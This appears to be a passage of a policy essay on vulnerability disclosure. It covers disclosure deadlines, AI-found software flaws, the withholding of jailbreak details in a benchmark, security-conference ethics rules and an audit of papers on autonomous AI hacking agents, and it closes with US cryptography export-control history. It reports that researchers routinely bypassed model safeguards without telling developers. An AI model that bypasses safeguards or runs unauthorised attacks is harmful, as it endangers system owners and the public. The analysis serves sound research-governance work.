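The international standard ISO/IEC 29147:2018 adopts coordinated disclosure. It gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and publishing advisories but sets no universal deadline for publication, so practice varies considerably. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows 120 days, during which VulnCheck may give details to its own customers. Makers of Linux-based systems share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list for at most 14 days. The security project Openwall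 recorded that a flaw in the cloud software OpenStack stayed private for 11.74 days in February 2026 and was announced publicly less than two minutes after the agreed time.

### Evidence on patching and attacks

By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and disclosed 95 of them before users could get a patch, so it counted 95.5% as fixed in time. Since February 2015, when it began offering a 14-day grace period, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The other 60 (3%) became public without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

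These numbers show that vendors could usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors faster, because Project Zero had no comparable group of flaws without a deadline and singled out improvements by only two vendors. Vendors might have become faster over the seven years anyway. They may also have fixed some of the flaws Project Zero reported faster by delaying other fixes, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

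Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws has a "neutral short-term effect" on what attackers can do. A modern attack often needs several flaws in sequence, and Project Zero typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to find the rest and make the attack reliable could usually have built a similar one from other flaws. Few attackers would therefore be in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, where they are skilled enough to use the report but not skilled enough to do without it.

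Project Zero observed no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws it published at the deadline and those it published after a patch. But it gave no count of the attacks. Both groups of flaws also became public, so the comparison can't show how many attacks would have happened if Project Zero had published nothing. The argument also assumes that turning a report into an attack takes a lot of skilled work.

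### When AI finds flaws and studies patches

Silvanovich writes that AI models have greatly cut the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack, and that it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they need none. If so, waiting 30 days after a patch to publish the details protects hardly anyone and may give users a false sense of secrecy. Models also make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, as Calif and Wiz did with PHP.

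In the invented example from earlier, 100 people could find a flaw alone and 50 more could use it only if someone published it. If AI tools let those 50 find it too, keeping the flaw secret no longer reduces the number of people able to attack, and each day without a patch leaves users exposed to 150 possible attackers instead of 100.

The AI company Anthropic reached a similar conclusion three days after Project Zero. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the vendor is making progress, and sets a seven-day target if attackers are already using the flaw. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still generally wait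 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The wait may hold back attackers who cannot analyse a patch even with AI, but it will do little against the ones Silvanovich describes.

Finding flaws is now much faster than checking or fixing them. While Anthropic's researchers were checking and reporting one flaw in the Firefox browser, its Claude model found 50 more inputs that made the browser crash. According to Anthropic, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged it to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one. Other projects have less capacity. In its first week, a campaign by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how already overstretched maintainers had to separate real flaws from plausible false ones. OpenAI had the firm's engineers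 review every security report by hand before sending it.

Anthropic's public dashboard shows the size of the backlog. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 without outside review. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%. Many of the reports may have been too recent for the projects to have fixed the flaws, so the share patched should eventually be higher.

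A backlog of this size weakens Project Zero's old defence of deadlines, which relied on having only a handful of unfixed flaws to publish. Anthropic has itself hesitated to publish on deadline. In June 2026 VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and 168 more would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Publishing on time would have put users of unpatched software at risk, but vendors that expect extensions have less reason to fix flaws quickly.

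Some maintainers no longer try to keep flaws found by AI secret. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, can normally delay a finished fix by up to seven days, or exceptionally 14, to coordinate its release (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*). New guidance in 2026 asked people to treat AI-assisted findings as already public, because several researchers tend to find the same flaws at the same time (quoted in Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that the maintainers of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree.

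One participant in *Documentation*, a discussion of the Linux guidance among its developers, objected that a flaw anyone could find is still different from one everybody has heard about. Immediate disclosure would draw attention to a flaw perhaps very few people knew of. This is Bostrom's attention hazard again, and it is a good objection when only one researcher has found the flaw, but less persuasive when reports of the same flaw keep arriving.

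The Linux developer Willy Tarreau described fixing flaws quietly by removing unnecessary details from the notes that accompany fixes and releasing the fixes quickly. In an exchange that Greg KH (2026) quotes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Yves-Alexis Perez replied that this also hides important fixes from people who build other products on the code. They miss some fixes because they cannot examine every change to every project, which an attacker using AI may be able to do.

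Anthropic has loosened its rules for sharing findings from Project Glasswing, its restricted security programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. OpenAI had already adopted its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* in September 2025. It covers how OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software, explicitly including those that AI agents find.

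### Flaws in AI models

One kind of flaw in AI models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safeguards would normally refuse. The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, so reporting it privately to one can leave the others exposed. The problem is worse for models with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Their developer can release a safer version but cannot recall or repair the copies people already have.

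In 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, had to decide how much to reveal about jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous requests, first as written and then in versions altered by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The public can see each model's overall grade, the scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates. The published results for types of harm and types of attack combine all eight models.

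MLCommons withholds the exact prompts, templates and code, and does not say which attacks it used. Those attacks all came from earlier papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so an expert could probably obtain many of them elsewhere. Withholding the details mainly stops less expert attackers from learning which attacks MLCommons thought worth testing. It also prevents developers from training their models on the prompts to get better scores without making the models safer in general. Some earlier benchmarks publish their attacks. JailbreakBench, for example, requires contributors to release their attack prompts so that others can reproduce the results.

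Because MLCommons could not take back anything it published, it judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow. It considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more specific than results combined across all models.

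Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts argued for more openness in this area, since results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can attach reliable margins of error. A wrong score could damage a developer's reputation or lead people to trust an unsafe model. MLCommons can't provide reliable margins yet because its automated judge makes too many mistakes and each type of harm has only 24 original requests. Disclosure deadlines for software flaws have no real counterpart to this condition, because a finder normally reports one defect that the vendor can reproduce.

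Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the withheld evidence under controlled conditions. These examinations have so far included a review of the attacks by a member of MLCommons, which is useful but less independent than an outside review. The rules also set no date for releasing the prompts. That is reasonable while people are still using models that nobody can repair, but removes the threat of publication that made software vendors act. The public grades replace some of that pressure. Developers of the eight models could have declined publication only if their licences or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of them did.

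## Conference ethics rules and papers on AI hacking agents

Disclosure deadlines are designed for flaws that have an owner who can fix them. Many security papers instead describe a general method of attack, or a tool for carrying one out, and their authors may have no vendor to warn. Much then depends on the academic conferences where computer scientists publish. The four most influential in security are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. By 2026 all four had ethics rules, and researchers were regularly submitting papers on AI agents that hack computers by themselves.

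### From the call for papers to a decision

The organisers first issue a call for papers, which lists the topics they want and the conditions authors must meet. One condition may be an ethics statement, a short section on whom the research could harm and what the authors did about it. Volunteers on the programme committee review each submission and can flag it for ethical concerns. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next. One or two members of an ethics committee examine the flagged paper and ask its authors questions. The committee can recommend rejection, but the conference's chairs decide, and they sometimes publish a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics attached.

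Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers and read 99 calls for papers dating back to 1998. Ethics first appeared in the calls in 2013, in a single sentence from USENIX Security. Committees were once small enough to discuss every submission in one room, where the chairs could watch for ethical problems. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, and several interviewees cited the conferences' growth as a reason for formal procedures.

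Most of the conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, which the United States Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It grew out of arguments over research on networks of infected computers, including whether a researcher may infiltrate one. The report has four principles:

- Beneficence means weighing the benefits of research against its harms, and reducing the harms.
- Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, usually through informed consent.
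- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open and accountable about methods.

These principles can conflict, as when a study would benefit many people but violate someone's right to consent. In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), USENIX tells authors who face such a conflict to explain how they resolved it. Some of Hantke's interviewees found the Menlo Report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

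### The Linux kernel study

Hantke's interviewees most often mentioned a study known as "hypocrite commits". Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, deliberately flawed code changes to see whether they would notice. The researchers did not ask for the developers' consent. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 meeting. After a public dispute that April, the developers temporarily stopped accepting the university's contributions, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

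Nobody outside the team reviewed the experiment's ethics before it began. The researchers later said they had not sought approval at the start because they did not consider the work research on people. The university's ethics board later exempted it for the same reason. Such boards exist to protect people who take part in studies, and developers checking code did not seem to be participants. The conference's reviewers saw the paper only when rejecting it could no longer protect the developers.

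IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees partly credited the controversy, although one called it only "a catalyst" for changes already under way. USENIX now tells authors that approval from a university board is not enough, because it does not expect such boards to understand security research well. Other researchers have proposed registering studies in advance or sending plans to a review board shared between institutions. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) advises authors to identify whom a project could affect as soon as they set its goals.

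Late review is a smaller problem for dangerous capability knowledge than it was for the Linux developers. When publication would cause the harm, a committee that reads the finished paper can still prevent some of it if the work is not already online.

### What the security conferences require

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. The conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX required every paper to have an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, and describe the harms they had reduced and those that remained. They also had to explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish it. USENIX acknowledged in the instructions that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical course.

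The other three conferences required less in 2026. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required an ethics section in every paper, but authors could write only "None". ACM CCS required one only if a paper raised ethical concerns, and referred authors to the USENIX policy for details. The NDSS Symposium made the section optional, but authors still had to anticipate and address the negative consequences of publishing. NDSS could reject a paper that didn't, regardless of its scientific merit.

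Security conferences have taken different approaches to their ethics rules for 2027. USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional again, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, which would leave more time for papers with new or serious risks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has made its rules on dual-use work more specific. Authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, should now discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. The NDSS Symposium has not changed its ethics rules.

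Meanwhile, the conferences press authors to release their code and data, known as artifacts, so that others can check the results. USENIX warned in its call for artifacts that it would reject accepted papers for 2026 if their authors withheld this material without a satisfactory reason. Preventing people from using an attack before defences are in place counts as a reason, and ACM CCS makes a similar exception. Release is still the default, however, so an author who wants to hold back attack code has to argue for it. For 2027, USENIX partly addresses this by asking authors to show reviewers such material in confidence where possible, even if it will never become public.

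### What the machine-learning conferences require

Machine-learning researchers began making similar rules in 2020, when NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The checklist now draws on a Code of Ethics, according to the 2026 NeurIPS handbook. For models with a high risk of misuse or dual use, the NeurIPS code recommends safeguards on release, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before getting access. Like the ethics statements that students sign on hacking courses, such agreements mainly restrain people who intend to keep them.

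Specialist ethics reviewers at NeurIPS have little direct power over acceptance. They usually look at a paper only after the main reviewers flag it, and NeurIPS (2026) leaves the decision entirely to the main review. The main reviewers are supposed to consider the Code of Ethics, so an ethical objection can still lead to rejection if they agree with it.

ICML asks for an impact statement, which doesn't count toward the page limit. Its ethics categories include legal compliance as well as privacy and security, and it makes authors responsible for obeying the European Union's AI Act where it applies. ICLR has a general code of ethics, which the European conference ECML PKDD used as a model for the code it drafted in February 2026. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) traces both codes partly to that of the Association for Computing Machinery, which Sullins taught to students of malware.

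The NeurIPS rule on releasing models fits hacking agents poorly, because such an agent is often a fairly small program that directs a model somebody else trained. Researchers who publish one may release no model but still give readers a working means of attack.

### An audit of 54 papers on hacking agents

In an AI hacking agent, one or more language models examine a target, choose an attack, carry it out and use the result to choose the next step. Researchers build these agents for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, argue that the agents carry a heavier ethical burden than, for example, a study that only measures something. Anyone who obtains an agent can use it to attack a system without its owner's permission, and connecting it to a better model makes it more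 capable.

Happe and Cito assembled 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They searched the Scopus database and kept 35 of the 215 results. They then checked 186 papers that cited either of two early, influential papers in the field, one of them their own, and added 19 preprints the first search had missed. Each paper had to present an agent as its main contribution and report results from running it. Agents that needed a person to approve each command still qualified. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, evaluations of what models can do, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write attack code, so their findings do not cover all research on AI and hacking.

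They assessed each paper on eleven dimensions. They took ten from the Menlo Report and the conferences' 2026 rules and added one on future models.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% had a separate section and another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| People affected and benefits | All named at least one group that would benefit; 56% named two or more |
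| Good and bad effects | 44% gave both; 7% weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual-use risk | 57% recognised it; 35% gave a concrete example |
| Effect of future models | 17% mentioned it; 4% said that misuse could also increase |
| Safeguards for the experiment | 91% described at least one; 33% described two or more |
| Ethics board | One paper reported an ethics screening; nine others that might have needed review reported none |
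| Disclosure of new software flaws | One paper found new flaws and reported them to the vendors |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 17% did so and none reported it to the model's developer; another 6% chose models with weaker safeguards |
| Release | 39% released code and another 11% printed offensive prompts; 7% withheld or restricted code for security; 43% did not mention availability |
| Advice for defenders | 31% gave some; 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers |

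The main finding is that 57% of papers recognised dual-use risk, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted three measures as concrete: reporting a flaw or bypass to those who could fix it, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and advising defenders specifically about AI attackers.

Almost every team used safeguards in its own experiments, such as confining the agent to virtual machines or having a person approve its commands. These safeguards reduce the risk that an agent accidentally attacks the wrong computer, but they do not protect the public after release, because anyone who downloads the code can remove them.

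The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a mitigation. Counting general advice, such as removing unneeded software, raises the share of papers with a mitigation from 15% to 33%. That advice probably deserves some credit because only one paper found new flaws. The other agents were mostly automating known attacks, and ordinary precautions help against those. Happe and Cito's most generous figure, 70%, treats every paper that did not mention its code as having withheld it to prevent misuse. It is hard to believe that so many authors had this reason and never gave it. Even with general advice included, 48% of the papers that recognised dual-use risk reported no countermeasure.

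The researchers followed the custom of reporting flaws for software but not for AI models. The one team that found new software flaws told the vendors, but none of the nine teams that got past a model's safeguards reported the bypass to the model's developer. Three teams did contact developers about dangerous capabilities they had seen. Researchers were already suppressing models' refusals in the two early papers from which Happe and Cito traced citations. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers now treat this as routine.

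Happe did the main coding, discussing difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded the papers separately, and both authors reviewed every disagreement. This should have caught slips, but the models used the same codebook, so the check could not correct a questionable definition in it. More importantly, the audit covers only what authors wrote, so it would miss a team that held back its most effective version without mentioning it. Happe and Cito also did not trace what people did with the released agents, so the missing mitigations are not evidence that anyone was attacked.

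### Why papers that released code mentioned misuse more often

Of the 54 papers, 27 released their code or printed offensive prompts, giving attackers material they could use. Of those 27, 70% recognised dual-use risk, compared with 44% of the 27 that did neither.

Most of the difference probably comes from papers that left a lot out. Of the 27 that released neither, four withheld or restricted their code for security reasons. The other 23 did not mention availability, and authors who omit one topic may well omit others. Happe and Cito's totals imply that three of those four papers recognised dual-use risk, compared with nine of the other 23. Authors who release an agent also have to defend that decision, and reviewers have an obvious reason to ask about it.

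Where authors published may also matter. Authors released material with 68% of the 19 preprints and 40% of the other 35 papers, and they discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often in the preprints. Both groups are small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the results give no sign that formal peer review, before the new rules, made authors more careful about misuse.

### Whether the agents help defenders

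Authors usually justify this research by saying it helps defenders. In 72% of the papers, the stated benefit was to make up for a shortage of penetration testers or to "democratize" security. In another 15%, it was to prepare defenders for attacks by AI agents.

The argument about a shortage of testers is plausible for an organisation that cannot afford to hire one. It could run an agent against its own network and fix what the agent finds. Because the agent itself would help the organisation, it would matter less that the paper contained no advice. But an agent that lets an untrained administrator do a skilled tester's work may also let an untrained criminal do it. The administrator still has to get the weaknesses fixed, while the criminal can use one immediately.

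The claim that these papers prepare defenders is easier to check, and the audit found little support for it. Only four papers explained how to hinder or detect AI attackers specifically, for example with a trap that wastes an agent's time. Only 17 included attackers among the people their work would affect. A warning that AI can now carry out an attack may still be valuable by itself, but less so with each further paper that automates the same known attacks.

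The balance can also change after publication. An agent that seldom succeeded with 2023 models may succeed far more often with a newer one, even if nobody improves the agent itself. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would increase the potential for misuse.

Giving the agent only to vetted testers would preserve some of the benefit but might exclude the small organisations that are supposed to gain most. It would also make it harder for other researchers to check the results. Happe and Cito suggest that AI companies could instead screen the requests that agents send to their models. They concede that this raises questions of fairness about who may use a model's hacking skills. Screening would also miss agents that run on downloaded open-weight models.

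### What the new rules may change

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether those rules work. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P later required, but authors can easily add one. Happe and Cito expect many authors to meet the rules by describing risks without reducing them. Testing an agent in an isolated laboratory usually doesn't require approval from an ethics board, and if the agent uses only known attacks, researchers have no new flaw to disclose. Even the detailed USENIX rules for 2026 allowed authors to list harms they had not mitigated. Some of the people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that stricter rules would only lead authors to have language models write their ethics sections.

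Happe and Cito would be more specific, asking authors to explain how defenders can protect themselves against the agent and how better models would change the risks. They would also ask authors to report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer, and to consult an ethics board if the agent reaches its target over the public internet. The new IEEE S&P rule on attack tools covers some of this. The relaxed USENIX rule could help if reviewers use the time they save to question authors about risky papers. But hacking agents are now common enough that authors may regard them as established research needing little analysis.

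A conference also has limited power over knowledge that is already public. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS all allow authors to post a preprint during review, and rejecting the paper does not remove the preprint. A conference can still withhold prestige, but that matters much less to a company that does not need the publication than to an academic seeking a job. Rules for AI laboratories would therefore have to rely on other pressures.

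## Cryptography research and the limits of government control in the United States

A government can put more pressure on researchers than a conference can, because it can prosecute them. In the 1970s, US officials considered prosecuting cryptographers, who study how to scramble messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. Until then, most work in the field had taken place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

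That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. For example, suppose both people openly agree to use 5 and 23. The first secretly picks 3, divides 5³ = 125 by 23, and sends the remainder, 10. The second secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. The first then raises 17 to the power 3, the second raises 10 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 17 but not the 3 or the 7. Anyone could find those two by trial and error when the numbers are this small, but an ordinary computer has no known practical way to do it when they are hundreds of digits long.

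### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warned the organization that cryptography papers at an upcoming symposium might violate arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

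Hellman, who was due to present work at the symposium with two students, asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, the lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you." The students let Hellman speak for them and stood beside him on stage. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised RSA, another system that doesn't require users to agree on a secret key in advance. They stopped distributing their paper while lawyers studied the letter and then resumed, according to the computing society ACM (1994), and the government prosecuted nobody.

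The government's legal position was weak. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes a May 1978 Justice Department memorandum that concluded the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. But the memorandum was internal and not binding, so the rules stayed in force and researchers still had to guess whether the government would apply them.

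Patent law gave officials clearer authority. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, not to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and set no end date. Davida and the university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order that June.

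Inman went to California to find out why academics cared about cryptography, since he knew of no buyers except governments and drug dealers. Researchers told him that commercial computers would soon need protection that the government would not provide. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA could not read. A bill to restrict publication made no progress in Congress, and Hellman doubted that such a law could work, because researchers would give a hundred talks before submitting a paper.

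### Voluntary review before publication

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

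In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts, changes or delays it wanted. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or obey the result. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

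By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases with the authors. Two years later Pierce declared the scheme a failure, citing the view that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That view is hard to reconcile with 46 papers from a field that published fewer than 100 a year, though some of the 46 may have come from MIT, which routinely sent the agency its cryptography papers regardless of the scheme.

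ACM found that the NSA had made few requests over the longer term. The agency had suggested "minor" changes to some papers, and some authors had agreed not to publish at all. ACM saw no lasting chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) came to the same conclusion, but it relied on ACM's report, so it is not independent evidence. Neither gave the number of papers reviewed or described those withheld, so it is impossible to tell whether the scheme ever stopped anything important.

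Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Officially it was still running in 1996, so it seems to have faded without anyone ending it. Review had suited cryptography when the field was unusually small. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and that the agency reviewing their papers was technically expert and rarely found one that troubled it. Those conditions disappeared as companies took up the subject.

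Even expert reviewers could miss the most important research. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get past review. Before the voluntary scheme began, the agency had already approved the grant proposal that led to RSA. According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal's wording was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

The government had more leverage over researchers it paid. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of new grant proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security. The NSA offered to fund Adleman's cryptographic work itself, but he feared that it would then classify the results, and the Foundation funded him instead. His grant required him to report anything that might need classification and to hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the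 same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. Unlike the study group's scheme, these conditions were binding once a researcher accepted the money.

### Fundamental research

Officials also used export law against other fields. Pierce records that in August 1982, government departments threatened sanctions to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. That year, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken national security.

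President Reagan largely accepted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed in September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. It tells federal agencies to leave the results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the agency should classify it, and should consider doing so before awarding the grant. This is meant to prevent officials from suppressing unclassified research.

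The directive makes an exception for restrictions already in statute, including export law. The export regulations therefore have their own exclusion for fundamental research. It covers technology arising from such research if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets or for patentable inventions. But a university that lets a sponsor veto publication on security grounds can lose the exclusion, and may then need a licence to share the work with a foreign colleague. The exclusion is meant to protect open science, but it also gives universities a reason to refuse some kinds of binding review.

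### A law professor's course

Export law can apply inside a classroom because an export does not have to cross a border. The arms regulations that covered cryptography until 1996 treated disclosing technical data to a foreign person as an export even within the United States, as Scarselli, O'Neill and Vasvari's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* pointed out. The Commerce Department has a similar rule for technology and source code, called the deemed export rule. Permanent residents do not count as foreign. A lecturer could therefore explain something freely to Americans but need a licence if a foreign student joined them.

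Peter Junger, the lawyers' client, taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. In May 1993 he wrote a simple encryption program to show future lawyers what an algorithm is, and wondered whether teaching it would count as an export. *Declaration of Peter D. Junger* describes how he called one office after another to find out. A Commerce Department official told him, "You are now in the world of bureaucracy, not of common sense." An officer at the State Department could not or would not tell him the criteria for needing a licence, and gave him a number at the NSA without the name of the person who would answer. She said that discussing the program in class should be fine but that posting it on the internet was a "gray area". When he pressed her, she said she could not answer hypothetical questions.

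To avoid the risk, Junger made students certify that they were citizens or permanent residents, with an exception for Canadians in 1994. He understood that a Russian graduate student was kept out of the course in 1995. He withheld his program from foreign colleagues and refused his dean's request for course materials for someone in China. None of the material was classified, and all of it except his program was available in books, in libraries or on the internet.

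He excluded the students from his course because nobody with authority would say what the rules meant. No official had ordered him to exclude anyone, and he had not applied for a licence before he sued in 1996. The government could fairly have said that he was more cautious than the NSA's employee had advised, but her opinion would not have bound a prosecutor. The rules exempted general principles and information in the public domain, but another official had told him that he could not qualify for that exemption by putting the program in the public domain himself.

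In 1997 Junger asked the Commerce Department, which had taken over export controls on most civilian encryption, to classify his materials. It replied that four of five programs needed an export licence. The first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, could be exported in print without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it included controlled software. Anyone abroad could have typed in the code from the printed page, so the distinction would mainly have delayed its spread.

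A district court ruled against Junger, holding that source code's function outweighs its expression. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

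The government could still regulate code after the ruling. Martin wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The evidence did not settle whether the encryption rules met that test. The government had also relaxed the rules while the case was pending, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new version. By then the case concerned posting programs on a website, and the judges did not decide whether Junger had needed a licence to teach foreign students in Ohio.

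### Bernstein's algorithm

Daniel Bernstein had begun a similar dispute earlier. As a graduate student at the University of California at Berkeley, he devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it with its source code and an explanatory paper, and to discuss it at conferences and in classrooms. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that supported his lawsuit, the rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He first asked the State Department for a ruling in 1992 and sued in 1995.

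Judges sided with Daniel Bernstein four times, even as the government changed the rules and moved responsibility for regulating encryption to a different department. In January 1997, officials agreed not to penalize him for teaching cryptography at the University of Illinois at Chicago that spring. He could give students software through a site accessible only from the campus network. Two months later, the lawyers had to amend the agreement so that students could also use the site from a dormitory.

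In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld Bernstein's right to publish, but a few months later it withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules on published source code in January 2000, and the court sent the case back to the trial court. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules and said that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them about every change to an algorithm. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, records that the trial judge ruled against Bernstein in July 2003 because he lacked standing to sue, though he could return to court if the government threatened him over something specific. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, said he would return if officials changed their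 mind and started "harassing Internet-security researchers."

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal blog post, accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down. Whatever the government's motive, cryptographers became free to publish while the constitutional limit stayed uncertain. Because a withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, Junger's case produced the firmer appeals ruling of the two, but that ruling left the national security question open.

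### Export rules for AI research and model weights

The Commerce Department's export regulations generally do not cover technology or software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, although encryption has some special provisions. Published AI papers, openly posted code, open weights and material taught in a university's catalogue courses normally fall outside the regulations. An unpublished university project can also be exempt if it qualifies as fundamental research. A company's secret training method does not qualify, and explaining it to a foreign employee can be a deemed export if the method is of a kind that needs a licence.

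In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added a control on closed weights, which a company keeps to itself. An exporter would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for some companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule exempted open weights and closed models less capable than the best open model. The second exemption makes sense because a foreign buyer who was refused one of these closed models could download a better open one.

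Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That left closed weights under the general export rules, which restrict dealings with certain countries and buyers, and for certain purposes such as weapons development.

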